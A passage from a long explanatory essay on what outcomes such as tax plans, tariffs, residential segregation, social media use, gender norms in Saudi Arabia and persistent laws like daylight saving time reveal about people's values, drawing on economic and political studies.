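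With taxes, the method depends on how people respond. Suppose a party could raise the tax on the highest incomes by an amount that would bring in €100 million if nobody changed their behaviour. If some top earners then worked less or reported less income, costing the treasury €40 million, the party would be taking €100 million from the rich to raise €60 million. If it is content to leave the tax where it is, it must give a euro held by the rich a weight of 0.6, compared with 1 for a euro of public money.

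If the change in behaviour had cost €100 million, the weight would have been zero, because the party would be willing to tax the rich up to the point where a higher rate would raise no more revenue. If it had cost €110 million, the weight would have been −0.1.

A negative weight suggests that the policy is not optimal under anyone's values. In the last case, undoing the tax rise would leave the rich €100 million better off and bring the treasury €10 million, which it could give to the poor. Everyone could gain, so the policy isn't Pareto efficient. Only someone who thought harming the rich was good in itself, and worth spending public money on, could think the higher tax was best.

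Jacobs and colleagues found slightly negative weights at the top of the income distribution in their main estimates. Studies of Denmark and France have found the same. But the Dutch result disappears if top earners respond less to taxes than CPB's figures imply. The negative weight alone therefore doesn't show whether the parties planned to tax the rich past the point where it helped anyone or CPB overestimated the response.

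The other anomaly is more robust. All four parties' plans implied more weight on people with middle incomes than on the poor, whatever Jacobs and colleagues assumed about how people respond to taxes. Left-wing parties gave the poor more weight, and the rich less, than right-wing parties did, but the differences were small, and every party's weights were close to those of the existing tax system.

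This is odd in a country where, as Jacobs and colleagues recount, a conservative-liberal prime minister accused the left of destroying wealth and the socialists accused the right of making the poor poorer. Perhaps the parties exaggerated their disagreements. Or perhaps they disagreed about as much as they said, but needed middle-class votes or expected vested interests to block a larger change. Jacobs and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, so they call their results "political weights" rather than welfare weights. A party's plan may reflect whom it cares about, but also what it thinks will win votes or make it acceptable as a coalition partner.

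The method also makes the parties look more alike. It treats every tax rate in a party's plan as one the party chose, including the many it left alone. A party that wants to overhaul the system but has the time and votes to change only two rates will therefore appear to endorse nearly everything it inherited. Dutch marginal tax rates barely changed between 2001 and 2011, through six governments and five general elections, but an observer can't assume that each party would have chosen the arrangements it inherited.

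### American tariffs in 2017

Industries, unions, members of Congress and foreign negotiators all influence American tariffs, which consist of thousands of separate rates. Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, used the tariffs of 2017, before the trade war with China, to estimate whose income the rates implicitly favoured.

Suppose each extra dollar of imported shirts costs garment workers 10 cents in lost earnings and leaves everyone else 10 cents better off. If garment workers have a weight of 2, meaning a dollar to them counts twice as much as a dollar to anyone else, each extra dollar of imports does 20 cents' worth of harm and 10 cents' worth of good. Leaving aside other reasons for a tariff, the best rate would equal the 10-cent difference, or 10 percent. An economist who sees a 10 percent tariff and knows how imports affect earnings can work backwards to the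 weight of 2.

Adão and colleagues studied tariffs on 71,689 combinations of product and country of origin. They grouped Americans by state and by which of 22 sectors they worked in, then used a regression to find the weights on these groups that best explain why some goods face higher tariffs than others. They assumed no particular political process, only that the tariffs were Pareto efficient for Americans.

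Nobody can observe what each of these imports does to each group's earnings, so Adão and colleagues built a model of the American economy to estimate it. They checked the model against the changes in earnings that followed the 2018 tariffs and could not reject its predictions. But the observed changes were noisy, so the test could have missed a fairly large error.

The wish to favour some sectors and states over others explained 31.6 percent of the variation in tariffs, with sectors accounting for 28.9 percentage points and states for 2.7. Chicago Booth Review's *Which Sectors Have Benefited from Tariffs?* (2026) gives figures from the newest version of the study, dated June 2026. A dollar earned in the apparel, metals or vehicles sectors counted for 140 percent more than the average American's dollar. A dollar earned in the most favoured states, Florida, Vermont and Wyoming, counted for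 7 percent more. Without this favouritism, workers at the 95th percentile of the gains would have earned $1,727 less, and those at the 10th percentile would have earned $621 more.

These estimates have changed a great deal. BFI's *Why is Trade Not Free?* (2023), a University of Chicago research brief on an earlier version of the paper, put the premium for the top three sectors at 450 percent. Those sectors then included textiles instead of vehicles, and Idaho was the most favoured state. The broad finding that sectors matter far more than states holds in every version and every alternative that Adão and colleagues tried, but the exact size of a sector's weight is much less reliable.

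Favouritism towards sectors or states does not explain most of the variation in tariffs. Governments also use tariffs to get better prices from foreigners or to discourage pollution. If goods that compete with those made by American metalworkers are also polluting to produce, a tariff meant to reduce emissions would look like favouritism towards metalworkers. Adão and colleagues have to assume that such overlaps are not systematic.

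Treaties also complicate the analysis, because trade agreements or the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) seem to have left the United States free to raise its tariff in only 3.6 percent of the cases. The weights estimated from those cases were still very similar to the main results. All the weights for workers in sectors exposed to trade were also positive, as they must be if the tariffs are efficient. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the tariffs are efficient, since an inefficient policy can also produce positive weights.

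### Society's values or the lobbyists' money

Rodrigo Adão told Chicago Booth Review that "society values transfers to some individuals much more than others". If so, Americans in 2017 valued a dollar given to a garment worker, metalworker or car worker more than twice as much as a dollar given to an average person. Possible reasons include that factory jobs may be hard to replace and that whole towns may depend on them.

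The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman gave a very different account in 1994. In their model, which they called "protection for sale", some sectors are politically organised and others are not. Organised sectors offer the government contributions that depend on which tariffs it sets. The government wants the money, but it also cares about the welfare of the whole population, and it treats everyone's welfare alike. Adão and colleagues show that the tariffs it then chooses imply these weights:

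- (a + 1) / (a + α) for people who work in organised sectors
- a / (a + α) for everybody else.

Here a is how much the government values a dollar of general welfare compared with a dollar of contributions, and α is the share of the population that works in organised sectors.

If a is 1 and half the population works in organised sectors, the weights are about 1.33 and 0.67. People in organised sectors count twice as much as others, although nobody in the model thinks they deserve to. The government has no favourites, and each lobby wants only to help its own members. The weights describe the result of their bargain, much as Ruth's bargaining weight describes how she and Sam split their spending. Nobody chose Negishi's weights either; they rise with wealth and describe the outcome of a market.

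Everyone's weight is 1 if every sector is organised (α is 1) or if none is (α is 0). The tariffs are the same in both cases, although in the first the lobbies pay for influence that cancels out and in the second there is no lobbying. Equal weights are therefore poor evidence that a government is free of lobbying, and unequal weights are poor evidence that a society favours some people over others.

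Adão and colleagues tested the lobbying account by checking whether sectors that spend heavily on trade lobbying have higher weights. They counted five sectors as organised: apparel, chemicals, electronics, oil and coal products, and primary metals. People who worked in these sectors had about twice the weight of other people, and this distinction explained about a fifth of the variation in weights. In Grossman and Helpman's terms, *a* is about 1.1, so the government valued a dollar of general welfare only slightly more than a dollar of contributions.

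The data give little support to a rival theory that presidents protect voters in swing states, where elections are close. Living in such a state raised a person's weight by 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

The evidence for lobbying is suggestive but thin. It rests on only 22 sectors, and motor vehicles, which had the second-highest weight, are not among the five organised sectors. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since an industry may receive protection because it lobbies, or lobby because it has protection to lose. Lobbying also leaves four-fifths of the variation in weights unexplained.

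One of these is caution. The economist W. M. Corden suggested that governments often try to prevent any large group from suffering a serious fall in income. Such a government would protect garment workers because foreign competition threatened their earnings, and the method would give them a high weight. But that weight would reflect what they earned before, and the government would do as much for any other group in their position.

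Political groups can also act strategically, as Ruth did when she turned down a move that would have raised the couple's joint income but weakened her position later. If future support for farmers depends on how many farmers there are, farmers may prefer a tariff that keeps people in farming to a cash payment that would leave them better off now. Adão and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their weights combine the value of a group's current income with the value of influencing future policy.

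A survey like the Mexican one would help to separate these accounts. If most Americans said that a garment worker's extra dollar was worth more than twice anyone else's, it would be more believable that the weights reflect society's values. If they said it was worth about the same, lobbying, caution or strategy would have to explain the difference. Strict limits on lobbying would also be informative, because they might change the weights within a few years without changing what anyone believed about garment workers. Adão and colleagues can't predict by how much, because their method describes only the political institutions that existed in 2017.

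### How much do countries value foreigners?

Tariffs also affect people abroad, who have no vote in the country that sets them. *A World Trading System For Whom?* (Adão, Becko and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much weight countries gave one another's residents, using 2001 tariffs on 5,113 products and a sample of 28 trading partners. A country that cared only about its own residents would use tariffs to push down the prices it pays for foreign goods. A country that set lower tariffs than self-interest alone would suggest, especially on goods that were important exports for a particular partner, was acting as though it placed some value on that partner's income.

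On average, a dollar for a foreigner counted the same as 75 cents for a country's own resident. This is surprisingly generous, given that most countries spend very little on foreign aid and few politicians win votes by promising to raise incomes abroad. Countries that gave foreigners more weight also tended to receive more weight from them, though this reciprocity was much harder to see in the tariffs themselves.

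Adão and colleagues call such behaviour "as-if" altruism because they think it requires no concern for foreigners. A government may keep its tariffs low because WTO rules oblige it to, or because it expects other countries to retaliate. In their model, a selfish country that fears retaliation sets the same tariffs as a country that has no such fear but cares about its neighbours, so both receive the same weights. Reciprocity fits the retaliation explanation well, and since it also appeared among countries outside the WTO, formal rules can't be the only reason for it.

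The average of 0.75 could therefore fall quickly if a large country stopped fearing retaliation. Adão and colleagues calculated that Americans' real income would rise by only 0.8 percent if the United States gave foreigners no weight and still got other countries, perhaps by threats, to value Americans as much as their own residents.

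## Can people produce an arrangement that none of them wanted?

Governments choose to set tariffs, even when lobbyists or the fear of retaliation push them to. Other outcomes result from thousands of separate decisions, without anyone choosing the overall result. The number of students who use TikTok is one example, and which streets in a city are mostly Black or mostly white is often another. Inferring people's values from these outcomes is riskier than inferring them from a tariff, because the outcomes may not be the best available by anyone's values.

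### A street of twelve households

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Schelling (1971) asked how far people would separate if each cared only about the mix of their own neighbours. In a very small version of the model, six households of type A and six of type B alternate along one side of a street. Each is content if at least half of its next-door neighbours are of its own type. A household at the end of the street has only one neighbour, so that neighbour must match. Starting from the left, each discontented household in turn moves to the nearest gap where it would be content, and the others shift along to make room. No household tries to predict what the others will do.

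| | The street |
|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B A B A B |
| After 1 move | B A A B A B A B A B A B |
| After 2 moves | A A B B A B A B A B A B |
| After 3 moves | A A B B B A A B A B A B |
| After 4 moves | A A B B B A A A B B A B |
| After 5 moves | A A B B B A A A A B B B |

Everyone is now content. But 73 percent of next-door pairs are the same type, although nobody required more than half, and six of the twelve households have no neighbour of the other type. Alternating pairs (A A B B A A B B A A B B) would also have satisfied everyone, with only 55 percent of next-door pairs the same type. The households didn't reach that arrangement because each move also changed the mix for people at the old and new addresses, and the mover had no reason to consider them.

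Schelling modelled 70 people in random order, each of whom wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be like themselves. At first 26 were discontented. After two rounds of moves everyone was content, but they had formed six solid blocks, and on average 81.5 percent of a person's neighbours were like them. He then put two kinds of counter on a board of 208 squares, leaving about a third of them empty, and moved each counter with too few matching neighbours to the nearest empty square where it would have enough. When the rule was that half of a counter's neighbours had to match, the counters ended up with about four matching neighbours for every one that didn't match.

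The degree of segregation depends on how many matching neighbours people require. When Schelling lowered the requirement to about a third, there were fewer than 1.5 matching neighbours for every non-matching one, and he called the segregation slight. A recent review, *Emergence* (2025), describes a version in which a 30 percent preference is enough to segregate the board, so the threshold seems to vary with the details of the model. Schelling's own trials don't support the popular summary that any preference, however faint, will segregate a city.

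He also modelled people who wanted three neighbours of their own type and did not care who else lived nearby. They separated about as sharply as the people who refused to be outnumbered. Someone looking at the finished board couldn't tell whether its residents were avoiding the other group or only wanted some neighbours of their own type.

### Wanting a mixture and getting separation

Schelling's residents don't object to living entirely among their own kind, so one could say that they were happy with the result. Pancs and Vriend (2003), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, instead gave everybody a strict preference for an even mixture over any other, and the groups still separated. On a board, they separated because people who couldn't have an even mixture preferred being in a large majority to being in a small minority. On a ring, they separated even without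 that bias.

Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, proved a similar result for people who trade homes. A numerical example shows why it holds. Suppose everyone rates an evenly mixed area at 10, an area with only their own group at 6 and an area with only the other group at 0, with ratings changing in a straight line in between. A Black household in an area that is 80 percent white rates it at 4, and a white household in an area that is 60 percent white rates it at 9.2. If they swap homes, the Black household's rating rises to 8 and the white household's falls to 7.6. The first gains 4 and the second loses 1.6, so the first can pay the second to agree and leave both better off, but the swap makes the whiter area even whiter.

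The reverse swap never produces a net gain, because the Black household would lose more than the white one gained. Zhang shows that every swap that does produce a net gain reduces the number of Black and white households living side by side, so in the long run this society is almost always segregated. This is true however strongly people like the even mixture, as long as they dislike being isolated more than they dislike being surrounded by their own group.

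Surveys suggest that people wanted less segregation than they lived with. In 1982, 55.3 percent of Black respondents to a national American survey said they would most like a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white. According to Zhang's figures from the 1990 census, only 2.5 to 6 percent of Black residents in eight large metropolitan areas lived in one, even counting anything from 40 to 60 percent as half. Respondents may have told interviewers what sounded decent. But *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (2025) recounts a 1991 test in which the geographer William Clark put surveyed preferences into Schelling's model. The model still produced segregation, even though these preferences did not match Schelling's assumptions.

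Average preferences also can't be used to predict when a neighbourhood will change, as *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) points out. Suppose a Black family moves onto a street with ten white households. The least tolerant household leaves when there is one Black family, the next when there are two, and so on up to ten. If a Black family buys each house that comes up for sale, all ten white households leave. But if the second household leaves only when there are three Black families, only the first household goes. The average number of Black families at which a white household leaves has risen only from 5.5 to 5.6, yet the street stays mostly white instead of becoming entirely Black. An observer who saw both outcomes would probably guess that very different people had lived on the two streets.

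### Covenants and the courts

Schelling left organised exclusion out of his model on purpose. He also left out separation by income, and he thought his own subject might deserve only third place behind those two. American cities had plenty of organised exclusion. A racial covenant was a clause in a property deed that barred sale or rental to specified minorities, and it gave neighbours something like a veto, since they could sue an owner who broke it. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled in *Shelley v. Kraemer* that courts could no longer enforce such clauses. (Three justices sat the case out because the deeds to their own homes contained them.)

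Developers may have put covenants where white buyers would have gone anyway, so a covenanted neighbourhood that is still mostly white doesn't show what the covenant did. Sood and Ehrman-Solberg (2026) address this problem in *The Long Shadow of Housing Discrimination*, which studies the county that includes Minneapolis. Developers there usually wrote the covenants when they divided up the land, and building started 13 years later on average. So some covenanted neighbourhoods were built just before the ruling and others, with the same clauses, just after it. The ruling changed whether white buyers could count on a judge to enforce the covenants, but not what they thought of Black neighbours.

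When the share of a neighbourhood's covenanted houses that were built before the ruling was about 33 percentage points higher, its share of Black residents between 1980 and 2020 was 0.6 percentage points lower. Because few Black people lived in these neighbourhoods, that difference equals 13 to 24 percent of the average Black share. Sood and Ehrman-Solberg attribute 6 to 24 percent of the segregation they observed in those decades to enforceable covenants. Both groups of neighbourhoods had the clauses, so the comparison measures only the effect of enforcement, and the full effect of covenants could be larger.

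The covenants also worked together with the process Schelling described. Developers used them mostly in lower-middle-class and middle-class areas near the city boundary, where neighbours had reason to fear that one sale would set off others. In more expensive areas, high prices kept people out.

The evidence on redlining, the refusal of mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, is more disputed. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency, graded city neighbourhoods on maps. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, compare areas on either side of the lines, and cities just above and below the population at which the agency drew a map. They conclude that the maps increased segregation and lowered home ownership and house values in later decades. Fishback, Rose and colleagues, in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs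 in the 1930s*, find that the maps had little effect on where two federal programmes supported mortgages. The HOLC lent broadly to Black homeowners. The Federal Housing Administration did exclude Black neighbourhoods, but it used its own method and began doing so before the maps existed. The dispute is much more about which documents caused the harm than about whether the government took part.

### Telling the explanations apart

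A segregated map could result from mild preferences, strong prejudice, court orders or mortgage rules. Someone who had only the map might conclude that both groups wanted to live apart, but many Black families did not.

House prices help show whether barriers or white preferences caused segregation. If barriers confine Black families to a few districts, those families compete for too few homes and pay more than white families do for comparable ones. If there are no barriers and white families simply prefer white areas, white families pay extra. Using house prices and surveys of attitudes, *The Rise and Decline of the American Ghetto* (Cutler, Vigdor and Glaeser, 1999) concluded that collective action by whites to exclude Black residents produced mid-twentieth-century segregation. By 1990 the legal barriers were gone, and whites were paying more than Black people to live in mostly white areas.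 *Desegregation Is an Unsung U.S. Success Story*, a Manhattan Institute piece by one of the three, adds that before 1970 Black residents paid a higher premium in more segregated cities, as one would expect if barriers were the cause.

Shertzer and Walsh estimate in *Racial Sorting and the Emergence of Segregation in American Cities* that white departures in response to Black arrivals explain 34 percent of the rise in segregation in the 1910s and 50 percent in the 1920s. Boustan reviews the wider evidence in *Racial Residential Segregation in American Cities* and judges individual departures like these more important than either collective exclusion or Black residents' own wish to live together.

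This supports Schelling's view that uncoordinated moves can divide a city. But it doesn't suggest that people's preferences were as mild as he assumed, because a family that sells when the first Black neighbour arrives doesn't want an even mixture. Cerqueti, De Benedictis and Leone Sciabolazza (2021) add that empirical studies have rarely found separation as extreme as the model predicts. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a short and admiring note, says the model has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of American segregation. That seems fair if it means that mild preferences didn't cause the segregation, but too strong if it also means that individual moves played no part.

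### When nobody wants to go first

Once a city is fully segregated, people who would like a mixed area may still be unable to live in one. A group of families could create one by moving together, but, as Schelling observed, somebody has to move first and nobody will. This is a coordination trap, because each family gains only if the others move too.

Suppose Jon and Noor both use a video app, but both would prefer that neither did. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to Jon and then to Noor.

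| | Noor quits | Noor stays |
|---|---|---|
| Jon quits | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Jon stays | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both stay, neither can do better by quitting alone, since that would mean falling from 3 to 0. If both quit, neither wants to go back. So there are two equilibria, and the one in which they both stay is not Pareto efficient. Economists call whatever settles which equilibrium people end up in equilibrium selection. Here it may be nothing more than the fact that both joined when everybody else was joining. (Game theorists know this kind of game as a stag hunt.)

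Jon and Noor could both quit without a contract if each were confident that the other would. Let p be the probability Jon assigns to Noor quitting. Quitting is then worth 4p to him, and staying is worth 2p + 3(1 − p), so quitting is better only if p is above 0.6. If p is 0.5, he stays, even though he would prefer that they both quit.

That they both use the app every evening shows only that each prefers staying to leaving alone. It doesn't show whether they would rather both stay or both leave, because neither can make that choice alone. An observer could easily conclude, without good evidence, that they like having the app.

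### What students would pay to lose TikTok

A researcher can offer people that missing choice. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money students would need, or would pay, to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Students knew that the researchers might make them a real offer, which they would receive only if their answers implied that they would accept it, so they had reason to answer honestly. These are the averages:

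| Four weeks in which ... | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| only the student quits | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| the researchers ask others on campus to quit too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| all participants on campus quit (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| all participants on campus quit (everyone's answers) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The usual way to measure what an app is worth to people is to ask the question in the first row. By that measure, TikTok is worth $55 to the average user every four weeks. But when asked about quitting together, the same users would pay for that to happen. Fear of missing out was the most common reason they gave for using an app they wished did not exist. A maps app, which has no social side, served as a check, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without it.

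The second row doesn't fit Jon and Noor's table very well. If the students were only waiting for one another, hearing that the researchers had asked everyone to quit should have made many of them glad to quit too. They still wanted $39 to do it. Perhaps they doubted that many others would accept. Or perhaps a student whose friends had all quit would still rather keep the app. In that case, the 2s in the table should be 5s. Jon and Noor would then each be better off staying whatever the other did, so someone would have to enforce a promise to quit together.

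The measured size of the trap also depends on the question asked. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app when they considered a four-week break for the whole campus, but only 33 percent said directly that they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46 and 57 percent. The participants were also college students, who are not typical users. Still, the average valuation changed sign when the researchers changed the choice on offer, and data on how often students open the app would not have revealed that.

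### Hiding what one thinks

Jon and Noor know what they both want, but people can also get stuck because they are wrong about one another. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference you don't hold because of social pressure. If enough people do it, they may produce what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one opinion and wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite. Kuran described the late Soviet Union as a place where many people opposed the regime but thought that others supported it.

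Lying about one's own views and misjudging other people's don't always go together. A man who falsely praises a dictator may know that his neighbours are lying too. People can also misjudge each other without any lies, because a subject never comes up.

Suppose eight of ten men in a neighbourhood think it is fine for women to work outside the home. Each of the eight would be happy for his wife to do so if he believed that at least seven of the ten approved, but each guesses that only six do. So no wife goes out to work. Every man then sees no working wives and takes this as confirmation that the others disapprove. An outside observer would make the same mistake and report that the men there want their wives at home.

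Mistakes of this kind may have helped to segregate American cities. In 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Sood and Ehrman-Solberg note that a white buyer might have valued a covenant only because he expected later buyers to pay more for a house in an all-white area. Such a buyer need not have been prejudiced himself, and he could have overestimated how prejudiced other people were.

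### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether correcting such a belief changes what people do. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many of the others had agreed, and the closest guess won a gift card. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low.

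The researchers then showed a random half of the men how the men in their session had actually answered. After that, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs.

| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| *Three to five months later:* | | |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
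| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |

All of these differences except the one in employment are statistically significant. Sign-ups rose from 21.4 to 33.5 percent among men who had guessed too low and hardly changed among those who had guessed too high. This is what we would expect if the correction worked by changing beliefs about other men, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Months later, men who had seen the true figures still gave higher estimates of how many of their neighbours approved than men who had not.

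Politeness towards the researchers could have inflated the 87 percent. To check, they ran a national survey of about 1,500 men and gave some of them a list of opinions, asking only how many they agreed with. A random subset of these men got a list that included the statement about women working. The difference in the average count between the two groups estimates the share of men who agree with the statement, without any man revealing his own view. Agreement was 80 percent by this method and 82 percent when men were asked directly.

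In that national survey, only 4 percent of the men had a wife who worked outside the home, but this figure is a poor measure of what most of the husbands think. The experiment doesn't show that mistaken beliefs account for the whole gap, since about two-thirds of the men who learned the truth took the gift card anyway. A man can also agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to do it. The wives, whose preferences matter at least as much, did not take part in the session.

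A second experiment did include women. A survey company offered about 300 of them a day's work, either by telephone from home or, for 20 percent more pay, face to face in shopping malls. It told a randomly chosen group of them that 82 percent of young married men approved of women working outside the home. Of the women who weren't told this, 18 percent chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among those who were told, and more of them turned up for the work. If a woman's own guess about public opinion also keeps her at home, her husband's reluctance can't be the only obstacle.

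*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, used the same questions and largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate others' support for allowing women to work. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how a woman's job affects her family. So people may misjudge others' views on whether women should be allowed to work without making the same mistake about whether mothers should. According to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Shaping gender norms*, researchers still need to find out whether correcting such beliefs would change behaviour elsewhere as it did in Saudi Arabia.

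## If an arrangement lasts, does that show people accept it?

The Saudi husbands lived with a custom stricter than most of them said they wanted. It lasted partly because each man misjudged his neighbours' views. Yet people often treat a law's age as a point in its favour, reasoning that if it were that bad, somebody would have repealed it by now.

An arrangement's survival is strong evidence that people accept it only if somebody would probably have changed it otherwise. Alice's intact vase was strong evidence that she cared about it because she would probably have broken it if she were indifferent. If a disliked law has an even chance of repeal after each election, it will survive ten elections only about once in 1,024 times, so its survival would be strong evidence that people accept it. If the chance of repeal is 2 percent each time, a disliked law will survive ten elections about 82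 percent of the time, so its survival is hardly evidence of acceptance.

### Rules that protect what is already there

Five legislators have to set a tax rate. Their ideal rates are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percent, and each prefers rates closer to their own ideal. If three votes are enough to change the rate, only the median legislator's 5 percent can survive every vote, just as only Lena's 21 degrees could in the flat.

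Now suppose a change needs four votes. If the rate is 4 percent, three legislators want to raise it and two want to cut it, so neither side can change it. The same deadlock occurs at every rate from 3 to 7 percent. Outside that range, at least four legislators want to move the rate in the same direction. At 2 percent, for example, everyone except the legislator who prefers 1 percent wants an increase.

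A 4 percent rate that has lasted thirty years is therefore very weak evidence of what the legislators want. An observer who knew the four-vote rule but not the legislators' ideal rates could conclude only that at least two of them want 4 percent or less and at least two want 4 percent or more. If three votes had been enough to change the rate, she would have learned the median legislator's exact ideal. If a change had required a unanimous vote, any rate from 1 to 9 percent would have survived.

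The final rate also depends on the starting rate. Suppose the rate starts at 2 percent and the median legislator, who wants 5 percent, makes the proposals. She needs the vote of the legislator who wants 3 percent, and he will accept an increase only to something below 4 percent, so she proposes a rate just under 4. If the rate had started at 0, he would have accepted anything below 6 percent, and she could have had her 5. Each of the five legislators wants the same rate in both cases, but the median legislator gets closer to hers when the old rate is worse for the legislator whose vote she needs.

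The political scientist Keith Krehbiel applied this reasoning to the US Congress in his 1998 book *Pivotal Politics*. Magazinnik's lecture slides in *Introduction to the American Political Process* set out his model. The median legislator proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. Senators can then filibuster the bill by refusing to let debate end, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to stop them. The president can veto whatever passes, and two-thirds of Congress can override the veto. Leaving the president aside, if we line the senators up from left to right, no bill can replace an existing policy that falls between the positions preferred by the 41st and the 60th. Krehbiel therefore expected gridlock, the persistent failure to pass major laws that majorities seem to want, even when one party controls Congress and the presidency.

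Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, generalises the argument to any political system. A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed for a change, and the winset is the set of policies that could replace the status quo. The winset shrinks as the required majority rises, and it can be empty. David Mayhew found that Congress passes about as many significant laws when the parties share power as when one party holds both Congress and the presidency, which seems to contradict the theory. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster gives the minority party a veto in both situations, which is plausible but is an explanation after the fact.

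Sometimes a status quo survives only because people are away. The European Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those present, to pass certain amendments. If a third of the members are absent, three-quarters of those present have to agree. According to Tsebelis, the Parliament's leaders concentrated votes on Wednesdays for this reason.

An observer who ignores the rules on who can block change may mistake their effects for national character. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) argues that having many veto players keeps deficits high in countries used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in countries used to low ones, such as Switzerland. If he is right, decades of Italian deficits are weak evidence that Italians like to borrow.

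### The American clock change

Most Americans change their clocks twice a year, but 63 percent want to stop and 15 percent do not, according to YouGov's *Daylight Saving Time* (2026), a survey of 1,053 adult citizens that October. Evans and Jones's *More Than Half in U.S. Want Daylight Saving Time Sunsetted* reports a January 2025 Gallup poll that offered people three arrangements. In that poll, 48 percent chose standard time all year, 24 percent chose daylight saving time all year, which makes both sunrise and sunset an hour later, and 19 percent chose to keep switching. Congress made the switch national in 1966, so the least popular of the three arrangements has lasted for sixty years.

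One reason the clock changes have lasted is that their opponents disagree about what should replace them, and polls differ on which replacement is more popular. YouGov found that 42 percent would make daylight saving time permanent and 28 percent would make standard time permanent. Gallup found more support for permanent standard time, and Rasmussen Reports' *Just 35% Favor Year-Round Daylight Savings Time* (2026) also found that more people would abolish daylight saving time than keep it all year. Opinions may depend on whether people are thinking about the morning or the evening. YouGov's respondents split evenly on whether they wanted it to get light earlier or later in the morning, but 62 percent wanted it to get dark later in the evening.

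First choices also don't always show which of two options would win a vote. Gallup did not ask for second choices, so its poll can't show whether the present system would beat permanent daylight saving time. If everyone who wanted permanent standard time would rather keep changing the clocks than have permanent daylight saving time, the present system would win by 67 percent to 24. If they would all rather have permanent daylight saving time, it would lose by 72 to 19. YouGov asked about each permanent time separately and found more support than opposition for both, which makes a large win for the present system unlikely.

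Congress has come close to ending the switch. The House of Representatives voted for permanent daylight saving time by 308 to 117 in July 2026, according to ABC News' *House passes bipartisan bill to make daylight saving time permanent* (2026). The Senate had still not approved the bill in early November, when Parry's *Trump Reveals Why He Paused the Senate Debate on Daylight Saving Time* (2026) described President Trump's complaints about the delay. ABC News' *Senate skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (2026) reports that several senators were holding it up, including some from northern states where the winter sun would rise very late. In 2022 the Senate passed a similar bill, but the House let it stall. The unchanged law therefore doesn't show that each chamber has voted to end the switch within the past five years, though never in the same Congress.

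There is some evidence that people accept the clock change more than they tell pollsters. Congress introduced permanent daylight saving time as a trial in the winter of 1973, during an energy crisis, and repealed it the following October. Public support had dropped sharply, partly because children were walking to school in the dark. Americans who now say they want permanent daylight saving time may not have thought much about how dark winter mornings would be.

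Federal law forbids states to adopt permanent daylight saving time but lets them adopt permanent standard time, which only Hawaii and most of Arizona have done (Lee 2026, *Trump Renews Push to Pass Bill That Would Make Daylight Saving Time*). The other states' inaction is better evidence of acceptance than the survival of the federal law, because each state could have acted without Congress. The evidence is still ambiguous, since a state that changed alone would be out of step with its neighbours for part of the year. Like Jon and Noor with their video app, several states might each prefer permanent standard time, but only if the others adopted it too.

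### Luxembourg's vote

A voter can have a share of the votes but no power to change anything. From 1958 to 1973, the European Economic Community had six members, whose ministers made decisions in its Council. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Under the qualified majority rule, a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

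Luxembourg had about one in 500 of the Community's people and one in 17 of its votes, which looked generous, but for fifteen years its vote could not change the result on any such proposal. It would have been decisive only if the other countries had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Kurz and Napel (2017), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*, remark that apparently nobody noticed.

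A small change in votes can also greatly change who holds power. If three shareholders hold 49, 48 and 3 percent of a company and decisions need more than half the votes, any two can win together, so all three have equal power. If the largest shareholder buys another 2 percent from the second, she can decide everything alone.

Under a 1966 political agreement known as the Luxembourg compromise, governments in the Council normally decided by unanimity even where the treaty allowed a majority vote. An observer relying on the treaty would therefore conclude that Luxembourg had no power to block decisions, although in practice any government could block almost all of them.

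In 1987 the Single European Act brought majority voting into regular use. Tsebelis credits this change with hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years. If he is right, many national rules had lasted because one government could veto changes to them, not because most governments approved of them. But governments gave up their vetoes partly because they wanted a single market, so their preferences may have changed along with the voting rule.

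### Silence in an Appalachian valley

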